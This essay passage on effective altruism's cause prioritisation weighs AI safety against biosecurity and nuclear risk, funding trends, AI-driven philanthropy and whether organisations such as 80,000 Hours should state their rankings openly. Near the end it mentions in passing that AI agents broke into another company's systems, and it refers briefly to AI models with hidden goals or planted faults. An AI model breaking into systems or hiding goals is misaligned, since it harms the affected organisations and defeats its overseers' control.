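Each cause should get a share of the budget proportional to its size times its tractability, however many causes there are. This rule can't be exactly right for a field with almost no resources, because it implies that the first dollar is infinitely valuable.

### Where the figure of 95% comes from

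Campos's claim that 95% of longtermists should work on AI fits this rule closely. He used Ord's 10% estimate for the risk from AI, though he thought the real figure was higher. His threshold for pandemics was a 5% chance of collapse, which he counted as a 0.5% existential risk. If the two problems are equally tractable, AI should get 10/10.5 of the workers, or about 95%.

But Campos said he assumed linear returns for the first few thousand people. On that assumption, with equal tractability, everyone should work on AI, even if the chance of collapse were 50%, because that would count as only a 5% existential risk, half the risk from AI. The two risks would be equal only if a collapse were certain. His threshold of 5% makes sense if returns are logarithmic, but not if they are linear. He may have meant that returns start to diminish once several thousand people work on AI, but then the right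 share of people to work on pandemics would depend on how many longtermists there are and how fast returns fall after that point.

Other assumptions give quite different splits. Under logarithmic returns, doubling the number of workers in a field halves the value of the next one. AI should get 99.8% of the workers if doubling cuts that value by only about 30%, and 82% if it cuts it by three-quarters. If returns are logarithmic but pandemic work is ten times as tractable, AI's share falls to two-thirds.

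Small errors in dividing workers between causes do little damage. With Campos's numbers and logarithmic returns, putting 10% of workers on pandemics instead of 5% would do as much damage as losing about 2% of the whole workforce. Putting 25% on pandemics would be like losing 14%.

### Money and people in each field

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety and gets most of its money from Tuna and Moskovitz. The table combines its figures with other recent counts, which cover different years and different kinds of spending.

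| Field | Philanthropic money | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | About $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion expected in 2026, from eleven funders | About 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025 |
| Biosecurity | $65 million in 2025 and over $150 million so far in 2026, from Coefficient Giving alone | No comparable count |
| Nuclear risk | $27.2 million in 2021, from all recorded philanthropy | No comparable count |
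| AI-enabled power concentration | No separate total | A few dozen people, not all full time |

The AI totals add up the entries in *AI safety funder bulletin*, many of which are best guesses. They count some money twice because some funders give to others that then make their own grants. The bulletin puts Coefficient Giving's AI grants at $400 million in 2025, while Coefficient's own *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $351 million for technical safety, security and building up the field. Coefficient expects to commit over $1 billion to the same work in 2026. Some commitments cover multiple years, such as more than $70 million over two years for the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research.

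The staff figure comes from *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, which estimates that about 600 people did technical work and 500 did other work such as policy and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. It counts people at organisations known for AI safety, so it misses many academics. It also includes some people who mostly do other things. For example, a researcher at one listed centre thought only about a quarter of its 25 staff worked on relevant topics. The list also includes the research group Apart twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* (2026) gives a similar total of about 1,000, but that covers only alignment and control.

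The estimate for power concentration comes from 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. MacAskill guessed in May 2026 that, within the effective altruism and AI safety communities, AI safety gets 10 to 100 times as much money and labour as AI-enabled power concentration, after adjusting for quality. By headcount alone, AI safety is roughly 20 to 40 times as large. If AI takeover were ten times as large a problem as power concentration and equally tractable, but had a hundred times the resources, the next worker would do ten times as much good on power concentration. But the two fields overlap, since checking AI systems for hidden goals helps with both.

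Governments spend far more than philanthropists on some of these problems. In biosecurity, for example, a US government request for $88.2 billion over five years comes to about $18 billion a year, more than a hundred times Coefficient's biosecurity grants so far in 2026. *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy?* treated the full amount as one year's budget, and a commenter pointed out the mistake. Much public money goes to preparing for ordinary outbreaks, so it may do little about the worst engineered ones.

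For nuclear risk, the result depends even more on whether government money counts. Philanthropic funding fell from $83.7 million in 2018 to $27.2 million in 2021, according to the forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues in 2025?* The MacArthur Foundation, which estimated that it provided about 45% of philanthropic funding for civil society groups in the field, announced in 2021 that it would leave. Toma (2022) expected its departure to leave a gap of about $5 million a year, after allowing for new funders. The Carnegie Corporation, now the largest philanthropic funder of nuclear security, has given just over $160 million in four decades, or about $4 million a year.

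One longtermist questioned whether this decline made nuclear work much more valuable for donors. He put total spending on nuclear risk, including by governments, at about $4 billion a year, of which philanthropy had provided about $47 million. Under logarithmic returns, halving philanthropic spending would double the value of the next private dollar if private groups do work that governments won't do, such as criticising their own arsenals. If both do the same work, the value would rise by less than 1%.

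Coefficient's grants allow a closer comparison because a single funder chose them. In 2025 it gave 5.4 times as much to AI as to biosecurity. That split is right if the existential risk from AI is 5.4 times the biological risk, assuming equal tractability and logarithmic returns and ignoring other funders' spending. Ord's figures put the AI risk at three times the biological risk, in which case the next biosecurity dollar would do 1.8 times as much good as the next AI dollar. With Cotra's ratio of ten, the next AI dollar would do about 1.9 times as much good as the next biosecurity dollar.

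### What the new AI wealth will change

AI safety may soon be much less neglected. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). If donors spent 10% of that each year, they would give almost $40 billion annually, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends.

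In the Asterisk discussion *What should we do about all this AI money?* (2026), the political theorist Rob Reich noted that even wealthy people have usually given away only 1% to 1.5% a year. He also worried that the money would sit in donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money to charities. Pledges by Anthropic's founders are not legally binding. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, therefore modelled how much would reach AI safety once donors had sold shares, decided how fast to give and chosen their causes.

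The value of an extra dollar for AI safety depends heavily on how fast donors give. Suppose a tenth of what they give goes to the field and returns are logarithmic. If they give away 10% of the $370 billion each year, AI safety gains $3.7 billion a year, which would triple its expected 2026 funding and cut the value of the next dollar to about a third. If they give away 1.5%, the field gains about $560 million a year and the next dollar keeps about three-quarters of its value.

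The money would also raise the cost of doing good in other fields. In August 2026, Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, argued that it would be good news if the marginal cost of saving a child's life rose from about $5,000 to $15,000 or more. Charities fund the cheapest effective help first, so a higher cost would mean that donors had already paid for the cheaper ways of saving lives. If the cost tripled, the next dollar spent on health would do a third as much good. That is the same fall as for AI safety in the faster scenario, so the order of the two fields would stay the same, though both would be less neglected.

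The prospect of this wealth is already affecting how much donors give to global health. The Next Web reports that about half of the $2 billion Coefficient expects to give in 2026 is a one-off increase for charities recommended by GiveWell. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* argues that AI wealth and short AI timelines now influence budgets for bednets and vaccinations, though little has changed for someone giving a few thousand dollars. Berger told Asterisk's audience that donors with cash today should probably spend it faster, because there may be fewer cheap funding gaps left to fill once the new money arrives.

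More money does less good if nobody has time to assess projects. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (Muehlhauser, 2026) says that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient would probably distribute over $30 million in their first year, and that without the hire the money would usually sit unused for another year. A good grantmaker is therefore very valuable, but the benefit is distributing the money a year sooner, not the whole $30 million. If a year's delay reduced the grants' value by a fifth, hiring the grantmaker would be worth about as much as a $6 million donation.

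Someone asked Muehlhauser why, in that case, five well-known AI safety groups could each still use another $10 million. He answered that some groups wanted money from other funders, some had plans that fell below Coefficient's standard, and others were waiting for an overworked grantmaker to review them. A small donor who knows one of these groups well may therefore find a good use for money even while billions remain unspent. Work that new donors do not want to fund may also stay short of money. Some effective altruists expect people who made their fortunes at Anthropic to favour the company, which could leave campaigns against AI companies underfunded.

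Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues that effective altruism's money mostly circulates within a small community. Based on a database of grants, it reports that Coefficient gave roughly $840 million in 2025, with nearly $490 million going to existential risk and the long term and about $150 million to global health. Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives a higher total of over $1 billion directed by Coefficient that year. The large increase in funding for GiveWell's charities came later.

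A new field has to recruit from people who already care about it, so funding like-minded people isn't always wasteful. Such funding becomes a problem when the same community chooses the projects, carries them out and judges the results, because its members may share the same mistakes. Jacobin also cites Anthropic's stock market listing, at a value of around $1.5 trillion, as proof that AI safety is no longer neglected. That valuation reflects the profits investors expect from selling AI, so it is a poor measure of spending on AI safety.

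### Evidence that extra work reduces risk

In some fields, charities can measure their results. GiveWell used household health surveys to check the effect of bednets it had helped distribute. 80,000 Hours reports that a ten-year campaign costing around $85 million persuaded hundreds of companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. By its account, this spared about a billion birds from cages, at less than ten cents each.

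Nobody can count existential catastrophes that didn't happen, so groups working on these risks mostly report what they did. NTI (2026), which works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, lists a coalition in Nevada against nuclear testing, a new programme for dealing with Congress and work on global norms for biotechnology funding. Such work could matter a great deal, but readers can't estimate from a list of activities how much the work reduced risk.

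Supporters of AI safety can point to Redwood, which helped investigate the July attack on Hugging Face. Berger told Smith that this kind of expertise would not exist without philanthropy. The investigation is good evidence that early grants created something useful, but it came after the attack and does not measure how far Redwood has lowered the chance of an AI takeover.

Critics doubt that AI safety is tractable at all. Jacobin argues that nobody has a reliable technical plan for safe AI, and that research meant to make models safer has often made them more capable. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post said that Coefficient's old grant to OpenAI looked terrible in hindsight. If some grants increase the danger, a field's average tractability could be low even if its best projects are excellent.

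The evidence is no better for the other risks. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* reports that the foundation decided to leave the field after a midpoint review. It may have thought its money achieved too little, but it also sets time limits on all its large programmes. 80,000 Hours says it is hard to tell what works against power concentration because so few people have tried anything, though it considers some technical measures promising.

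Treating every field as equally tractable is only a starting point. Berger describes much of Coefficient's work as "hits-based giving", in which perhaps 1% of grants produce nearly all the value. Such a funder can't easily learn from its failures, since it expects most grants to fail. Funders could at least measure intermediate results, such as how often auditors find a fault that researchers have planted in an AI model, or how quickly sewage tests detect a new virus.

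### Why urgency can favour AI

Coefficient gives short timelines as a reason to spend faster on AI. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so it considers a dollar received today more useful than one received in two years. If transformative AI is a few years away, money that arrives later may not help at all.

Suppose AI and pandemics are equally large and tractable problems, and a community can spend $1 billion a year for twenty years. If returns are logarithmic in the total each field receives, the best split is $10 billion each. But if work on AI can only help during the first five years, the community should spend the first $5 billion on AI and the remaining $15 billion on pandemics. During those five years, the next dollar should go to AI even though AI is no larger a problem and soon has far more money than pandemics.

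This example assumes that pandemic work can wait. But a pandemic might strike in the first five years, and it would be hard to spend $15 billion on biosecurity later if nobody had trained experts in it. A rush into AI would also lower returns, because organisations would try to grow too quickly. If AGI took thirty years, the community would have neglected pandemics for no good reason. Coefficient hedges by having one team plan for advanced AI arriving within a few years while its other AI teams allow for a range of dates. Urgency is also as good a reason to work on power concentration as on AI takeover, since the same technology could cause both.

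### One person's choice and the community's division

Even when a community knows the best way to divide its members between fields, where the next person does the most good depends on how many already work in each. Campos's numbers make the risk from AI 20 times as large as the risk from pandemics. Assuming logarithmic returns and equal tractability, if 900 of 1,000 longtermists work on AI and 100 on pandemics, the next person does about 2.2 times as much good in AI. If 980 work on AI and 20 on pandemics, the next person does about 2.5 times as much good in pandemics. If everyone read the same ranking and moved at once, they could easily overshoot the best division.

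When workers are divided optimally between two fields, an additional worker of ordinary ability does equal good in either, so people should choose based on their own skills. Someone twice as productive in biosecurity as in AI should go into biosecurity unless an additional worker of ordinary ability does more than twice as much good in AI.

It also matters whose effort counts towards the 95%. If Campos's split describes the best use of the whole world's resources, longtermists should look at what everyone else is doing and work on whichever risk has less than its share. Suppose the world's useful effort on the two risks amounts to 2,000 workers, of whom 1,000 are longtermists and 200 of the others already work on pandemics. Pandemics should get only about 95 workers in total, so every longtermist should work on AI. If the other 1,000 all worked on AI, about 95 longtermists should work on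 pandemics.

A job applicant also has to ask who would do the job otherwise. Muehlhauser says that when a strong candidate turns down Coefficient, it often hires nobody in their place. This gives someone with an offer a good reason to accept it, though it is a weaker reason for others to apply. A reader noted that the recent graduates Muehlhauser had named as successful hires had all studied at Harvard or Oxford.

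80,000 Hours ranks power concentration among the most pressing problems in the world, but thinks most people should keep it in mind without working on it directly, because badly executed plans could backfire. It says working on the problem is probably the best thing the few people who are well placed to help could do.

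## Whether to state priorities openly when they may change

An organisation that has ranked causes must decide how much of its ranking to share. A careers adviser who thinks AI matters most could say so in the first conversation, or could teach people to compare causes and let them reach their own conclusions. The decision is awkward when the ranking may change, because some people will have switched careers based on the old one.

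### What to tell newcomers

*Should EA Introductions Be More Transparent About the State of Cause Prioritization?* argues that many introductions to effective altruism explain how to compare causes without saying how unequal the results have been, which it calls "deception by omission". The organiser who wrote it, from the effective altruism group in Bath, admits to a similar fault in mentioning climate change and pandemics before AI when talking to students at a stall. The post also describes a member of the group, interested in conservation and plant biology, who went to a student conference in London in 2025. About half the organisations there worked on AI, and she came home wondering whether the movement had much to offer someone like her.

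The post cites a larger London conference where about half the organisations also worked on AI, or on AI and biosecurity. It also cites the 2024 EA Survey, in which the biggest source of dissatisfaction was the movement's choice of causes, especially its perceived overemphasis on AI and longtermism. The organiser infers from survey figures that people shift towards longtermist causes as they become more involved, but the figures compare different people, so they can't show that anyone shifted. The student conference is imperfect evidence too, because its organisers approached a wide range of groups and mostly those working on existential risk accepted.

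The organiser would tell newcomers that effective altruists should in principle be open to any cause, but that most of the movement's funding and jobs are in AI safety and other longtermist work. They would add that people still argue about this and that those with other interests are welcome. The introductory course could include a page of figures on funding, conferences and surveys, updated annually.

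Readers soon challenged the claim about funding. One pointed out that GiveWell probably still directed more money each year than any other group in the movement. Another noted that a climate fund run by the charity Founders Pledge had just received $50 million, more than the movement's largest funder was giving to biosecurity in a year. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP in November 2026 that global health had received much more money than AI for many years. Yet by Jacobin's count, Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants for existential risk and the long term were more than three times its grants for global health. Both claims can be true, because GiveWell has many donors besides Coefficient Giving. Anyone writing an honest introduction therefore has to say whose money they are counting, and treat money and jobs separately.

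This mistake also shows a benefit of openness. Readers could correct the claim because the organiser had published it. If it had circulated only in private, newcomers might have kept hearing it for years.

Other readers objected to the suggestion that the movement was pretending to be cause neutral, since a cause-neutral movement can still fund causes unequally. But the organiser's complaint still holds, because someone who hears only about the method, and not that most people using it have already reached a conclusion, will get the wrong idea of what they are joining.

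One objection the post answers is that a two-minute pitch has no room for funding figures. The organiser thinks the figures matter more in later conversations and in the first few meetings, when people decide whether to get seriously involved. Another objection is that nobody can mention every cause a newcomer might care about, but an organiser can say that the movement concentrates on a few. A third is that some people will leave when they hear this. Others may join because they care about those causes, and Chana Messinger, whom the post quotes on honesty in community building, thinks it is useful for someone to learn that a project isn't for them.

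One reader thought the organiser and the student had both misunderstood the movement by treating it as a source of jobs. The reader argued that the movement, like a church, has a few paid positions and many members who will never hold one, and that it offers those members ideas about how to give. Another reader replied that the movement's organisations do try to place people in jobs, and that a student deciding whether to spend a weekend at a conference should know in advance what most of the talks will be about. The second reader seems right to focus on the student's decision, since she has other uses for her weekend even if she never wants a job.

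### Reasons to keep a ranking quiet

People may copy a published ranking instead of thinking for themselves. Suppose 101 people each compare two causes independently, and each has a 60% chance of picking the better one. A majority of them will be right about 98% of the time. If they all follow a respected organisation instead, and it is right 75% of the time, so are they, and nobody will be left to notice when it is wrong. In practice, people in one movement read the same articles and share many errors, so their majority is much less reliable than 98%. A published ranking could make their views even more alike.

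Publishing a ranking can also drive away the people most likely to find fault with it. If 30 of 100 newcomers favour AI and the ranking puts off half of the other 70, then 30 of the remaining 65, or 46%, favour AI. Support in the next survey will rise from 30% to 46% even though nobody has changed their mind, and the organisation may take this as confirmation. The organiser in Bath considered this the most serious objection, but replied that the same people leave anyway, after spending more of their time. That answers the concern about fairness to newcomers, but it is less convincing about lost ideas, because people who stay for a year before leaving can share their objections during that year.

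Ranked lists also don't show how close the options are. In the worked example based on Ord's figures, a list would put the pandemic project above the AI project, even though the pandemic project had only about a 57% chance of being better. Hindustan Times' *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an editorial from The Economist, makes a broader complaint about margins of error, arguing that nobody can truly weigh up choices that affect billions of people now and unknown numbers later.

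Announcing a priority makes it harder for an organisation to abandon. The organisation hires specialists, attracts donors who share the priority and builds a reputation around it, and its leaders would lose face by reversing it. Keeping the priority secret removes only some of this pressure. A group that has hired thirty AI specialists will find it hard to change course even if it never told the public why it hired them. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to point out that the group should change course, because they don't know its priorities.

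### CFAR and the appearance of neutrality

The conflict between openness and a wide audience came up in December 2016, when the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Californian non-profit that ran workshops on clear thinking, announced a focus on AI safety. Anna Salamon, one of its founders, said that poor thinking held AI safety back more than a shortage of supporters did, so CFAR would try to improve how people working on existential risk reasoned, alone and together.

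Several people told her that they also considered AI safety extremely important, and that this was why CFAR should stay cause neutral. They feared that an explicit focus on AI would put off some of the varied people who might otherwise attend.

These critics used "cause neutral" to mean having no declared favourite, but cause neutrality in the usual sense allows one. If CFAR had kept quiet about its focus in order to attract people who might then work on AI, it would have misled them about why it wanted them there. Students of reasoning have particular reason to want to know what their teacher hopes they will conclude, because a teacher can unintentionally favour a conclusion through the choice of examples. The critics were right that a wide audience is valuable, but CFAR could have stated its focus and still sought a wide audience by welcoming people who disagreed with it.

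### 80,000 Hours' shift to AGI

80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, though for years it also gave advice on many others. On 20 March 2025 it announced that it would focus on helping people make the transition to AGI go well. Bowerman (2025), in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, explained that AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most staff would have predicted five years earlier. Governments and companies had not yet settled the laws and norms for AI, so people still had a chance to influence them, and 80,000 Hours thought it could help more people do so.

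The announcement supported the 2030 date with forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus, research on the limits to building larger models, and the views of AI company insiders. This evidence is about when AGI will arrive, not how dangerous it will be or how much careers advice can reduce the danger.

80,000 Hours kept its old articles online and continued to list some jobs in other fields, but said it would probably publish nothing new on topics unrelated to AGI for the foreseeable future. Staff would choose projects by how much they helped AI go better, so an article on engineered pandemics might still qualify. 80,000 Hours admitted that this was a bet and that it would leave other causes more neglected. It suggested that someone start a careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security, and named two existing organisations that advise people on other problems, Animal Advocacy Careers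 and Probably Good. Announcing the change openly allowed others to respond to the gap it would leave.

Many readers were unhappy. One, Zach, worked on AI full time and was mostly persuaded by longtermism, but thought the uncertainty was too great for a central organisation to commit entirely to one cause. He noted that about 30% of effective altruists say they would not have joined if the movement had not focused on their own top cause. He added that AGI might be arriving sooner, but that it was unclear whether the case for considering it an existential risk had become stronger or weaker.

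Messinger, who had recently joined the staff, replied that she wanted organisations to act on what they believed. She accepted that the decision could still be a mistake if it put off readers, if 80,000 Hours had misjudged the size of the risks, or if it damaged the community that produces new ideas and people. Another reader thought her reply was better than the announcement, which had made a careful decision look poorly thought through. The head of the web programme, who had reviewed the announcement, wished it had shown more awareness of the downsides.

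Rocky, another reader, wanted 80,000 Hours to keep its name for careers advice on many causes and put the AGI work in a new organisation. 80,000 Hours had spent thirteen years building trust and a prominent place in search results, which smaller groups could not quickly replace. A staff member replied for 80,000 Hours that a separate website remained possible, but that the existing one did not reflect how urgent they thought AI was, and they wanted to describe their views honestly. Binksmith, also on the staff, hoped the new focus would make the site clearer about what they considered most pressing. These replies answer the charge of misleading readers, but honesty alone did not require 80,000 Hours to stop writing about other causes. It could have stated its priorities prominently on a site that still covered those causes.

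A newcomer made a different complaint in *80000 hours pivots to ai and how ea should handle community*. The writer thought the decision might be justified but was uneasy about the lack of transparency and input. Publishing a decision lets people plan around it. Consulting them first might have revealed drawbacks the staff had missed, though 80,000 Hours would still have had to decide whose objections counted.

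### What would make 80,000 Hours change its mind

In its 2025 announcement, 80,000 Hours set a "reasonably high threshold" for changing its overall strategy. It also said it was planning to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong, such as new information about the path of AI. One reader asked it to promise publicly to return to a broader focus if AI investment fell below a stated amount, or if models failed a stated test by 2030.

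The proposed conditions would have made the pledge easier to check, but they have weaknesses. Investment might collapse in a financial crisis without making AGI much safer. Models might pass every test while the reason to work on AI disappeared, for instance because the field had more money than it could use. A 2030 deadline would also leave five years without a check. Better conditions would depend on what determines the ranking, including the size of the risk and how much one more worker can reduce it.

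80,000 Hours has changed its forecast since then. The forum version of its announcement refers to AGI by 2030, while the current website version, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, refers to AGI "within the next decade". According to a footnote, the website also referred to 2030 until January 2026. The staff now think AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, and give neither period a probability above 50%. Recording the change is good practice. But 80,000 Hours kept its strategy, and the announcement never specified how late AGI would have to be for the strategy to change, so readers can't tell whether the new forecast was close to that point.

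The May 2026 strategy page from 80,000 Hours is firmer about the ranking. The organisation now focuses on power-seeking AI, extreme power concentration and biological risks that AI makes worse, which it considers the world's most pressing problems "by a considerable margin". It calls itself cause neutral and says its priorities would change if it no longer thought that making advanced AI go well was the most pressing problem, but the page does not name any signs that would show this. The page says that AI able to do the most economically valuable intellectual work will probably exist by 2040, and a footnote explains that staff chose a conservative date so that the page would not go out of date. This makes the page less useful for checking whether the forecast behind the strategy has changed.

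The size of the "considerable margin" matters to anyone whose skills suit a field other than AI. A virologist who would be five times as productive in biosecurity as in AI should stay in biosecurity if the margin is threefold, but move to AI if it is thirtyfold.

A staff member has since argued that 80,000 Hours should keep teaching the movement's general ways of thinking, because nobody has a reliable plan for AGI and people working on it will need to change course. One critic replied that the movement's answer on AI had already stopped changing, and that in practice the movement supplied talented people to Anthropic. *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* (hbesceli, 2026) raises a similar worry, that the movement as a whole may have become more ideological and less interested in finding the truth. If so, a promise to follow the evidence is less reliable than it seems, and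 dates and conditions that outsiders can check matter more.

### "Existential risk" or "longtermism"

People who agree on a priority may still disagree about which reason to give for it. Scott Alexander argued that advocates should talk about existential risk rather than longtermism, because most people find the danger to themselves and their families more persuasive than the value of the distant future.

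The argument returned in the discussion of 80,000 Hours' new strategy. Zach wrote that putting existential risk first on altruistic grounds seemed to require longtermism, and a reader cited Alexander's post to argue that it didn't. Zach replied that the post was about how to motivate people. He agreed that longtermism was the wrong starting point for most conversations, but thought an impartial donor would still need it to put existential risk ahead of animal welfare and global health. Greg Colbourn answered that nobody needs a philosophy to want to avoid being killed by AI. That is true and gives people a reason to worry about AI, but Zach was asking why a donor should put AI ahead of everything else.

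Some people object that talking only about existential risk hides the speaker's real motives. Whether this is fair depends on the speaker. If an advocate tells parents that AI threatens their children, but would keep working on AI exactly as before if convinced that the danger was two centuries away, the children were never the main reason. Many other people expect the danger within their own lifetimes, and they hide nothing by leaving out the distant future.

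The omission matters most when the two reasons lead to different decisions. A donor who gives to protect people alive today might object if the money paid for a refuge meant to let a few thousand survivors rebuild civilisation. An organisation that would fund such a refuge for the sake of future generations should tell its donors so. The 2026 strategy of 80,000 Hours does reasonably well by this standard. It introduces its focus as problems on an "existential" scale, and further down the same page lists improving the prospects of all future generations among its basic moral assumptions.

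### The attacks of 2026

In September 2026, after the leaders of several AI companies called for slower development, the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism by name. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, said the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. The administration argued that the movement's view of AI could make the United States fall behind China.

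A memo by an outside adviser to Trump circulated in the White House. It accused effective altruists of putting "shrimp over families" and hypothetical future people over the living, according to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). The memo also brought up abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds.

Openness made some of these attacks easier. Effective altruists had discussed the welfare of shrimp on a public forum. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, used the movement's own survey to describe its members as mostly male, white, young and left-leaning, and so easy to caricature as an out-of-touch elite. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* cited old forum accounts, a 2016 conference talk and publicly disclosed donors as evidence of a planned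 campaign. Those records show that the people and groups had ties to one another, but not that anyone planned the campaign, since people who share a worry and a funder often react similarly to the same event.

But published priorities do not seem to have provoked the attacks. 80,000 Hours had ranked AI first for ten years before the attacks, which came after AI agents had broken into another company's systems and Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for slower development. Singer gives a similar account in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, and thinks the movement's concern with extinction and future generations angered the administration. Longtermists could have avoided that anger only by staying out of the debate on AI policy, which would have meant giving up much of what they hoped to achieve.

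Keeping a distance from the movement did not protect Anthropic. Amodei has insisted he is not an effective altruist, and his sister Daniela, the company's president, said in 2025 she didn't identify with the term. The memo still named him as one of the people who built the movement, and cited her marriage to Karnofsky, who once led a philanthropy dedicated to AI safety. The company might have fared worse if its leaders had embraced the label, so this one case can't show how much harm silence does in general.

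Effective altruism has no leader or official spokesperson. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, told AFP he thought this was good, though it sometimes meant that "the story doesn't get told". Robinson saw the attention as a chance to open up, and stressed that AI safety was only one part of the movement. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, Singer (2026) responded to the jibe about shrimp by pointing to the hundreds of thousands of lives that donors to GiveWell's charities expect to save. He also cited polling in which most people familiar with the movement's ideas supported it, though people who learn about those ideas may already be more sympathetic than others.

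Olvera complained that much of the movement wasn't speaking up, which left the public to judge it by its loudest members. From her own conversations, she suspects that many people who speak as if AI will almost certainly kill everyone are exaggerating to make others act, and privately think the chance is real but smaller. If she is right, they are open about their priority but overstate their confidence, which invites accusations of fanaticism and misrepresents the evidence.

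It is hard to tell what the attacks achieved. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and reports that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the attacks began, though other events in those weeks could explain the increase. The editorial in Hindustan Times observed that critics found it easier to attack the people than to answer their warnings about AI, but it also objected to the movement's calculations. A group that has published its estimates can answer such objections with numbers.

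The political case for secrecy also depends on how likely the secret is to last. Suppose that stating a priority openly would do some political damage, and that hiding it would do four times as much if it came out and none otherwise. Hiding it is then the better choice only if the chance of discovery is below 25%, which is an optimistic estimate for a movement whose members argue on public forums and whose funders publish their grants.

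### How to state a priority that may change

A useful statement of a priority should say how confident the organisation is that it has ranked the causes correctly, and how easily new evidence would change that confidence. Suppose one person has seen a bent coin land heads in 7 of 10 tosses, and another has seen 700 heads in 1,000. Both might put the chance of heads at 70%. If the next ten tosses all come up tails, the first person should drop to about 35% (7 heads in 20), while the second should stay at about 69% (700 in 1,010). Most estimates of existential risk are more like the first person's, because they rest on little evidence and new evidence could change them a lot.

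The statement should then name events that would make the organisation reconsider, and choose them before they happen so that nobody can explain them away afterwards. It needs a review date as well, because the ranking may go wrong in a way that none of the listed events would reveal. Here is how a careers service might put all this together, with invented figures:

> *January 2027.* We think most of our readers would do more good by working on AI than on any other problem, and we are 75% confident of this. The most likely alternative is biosecurity. Our best guess is that an extra person of ordinary ability does three times as much good in AI as in biosecurity, but the true figure could easily be anywhere from a third to thirty times. Much of our confidence depends on when AGI will arrive, so it could fall to 50% within a year. We will review this ranking by 31 January 2028, or earlier if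 our middle estimate for AGI moves beyond 2045 or good AI safety groups start to run out of useful work for new people. We will change our focus if another problem comes out ahead at two reviews in a row. Until then, about four-fifths of our new articles will be about AI, and readers interested in conservation will probably find better advice elsewhere.

The figures have to be consistent. If the service is 90% sure that the true ratio lies between a third and thirty, and its errors follow a lognormal distribution, AI has about a 79% chance of ranking above biosecurity. Allowing for the chance that a third problem ranks above both lowers this to roughly the stated 75%.

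Readers can also work out how much evidence it would take to change the ranking. Confidence of 75% means odds of three to one, so it would fall below 50% only if the service saw evidence more than three times as likely if its ranking were wrong as if it were right. At 95% confidence, the evidence would have to be more than nineteen times as likely. An organisation that says it is 95% sure therefore implies that very little of the coming year's news should change its mind.

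The two-review rule is a specific way to set a high threshold for change. Noisy estimates could change the order of causes every year, and an adviser who switched each time would leave people halfway through training for a cause that was no longer the priority. If the first review was right, waiting for a second delays the change by a year. That could be too slow if AGI is close, in which case the service should review its ranking every few months.

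The service should publish each review even if nothing changes. Otherwise, a reader who finds the statement in 2029 can't tell whether the staff have re-examined the ranking or forgotten about it.
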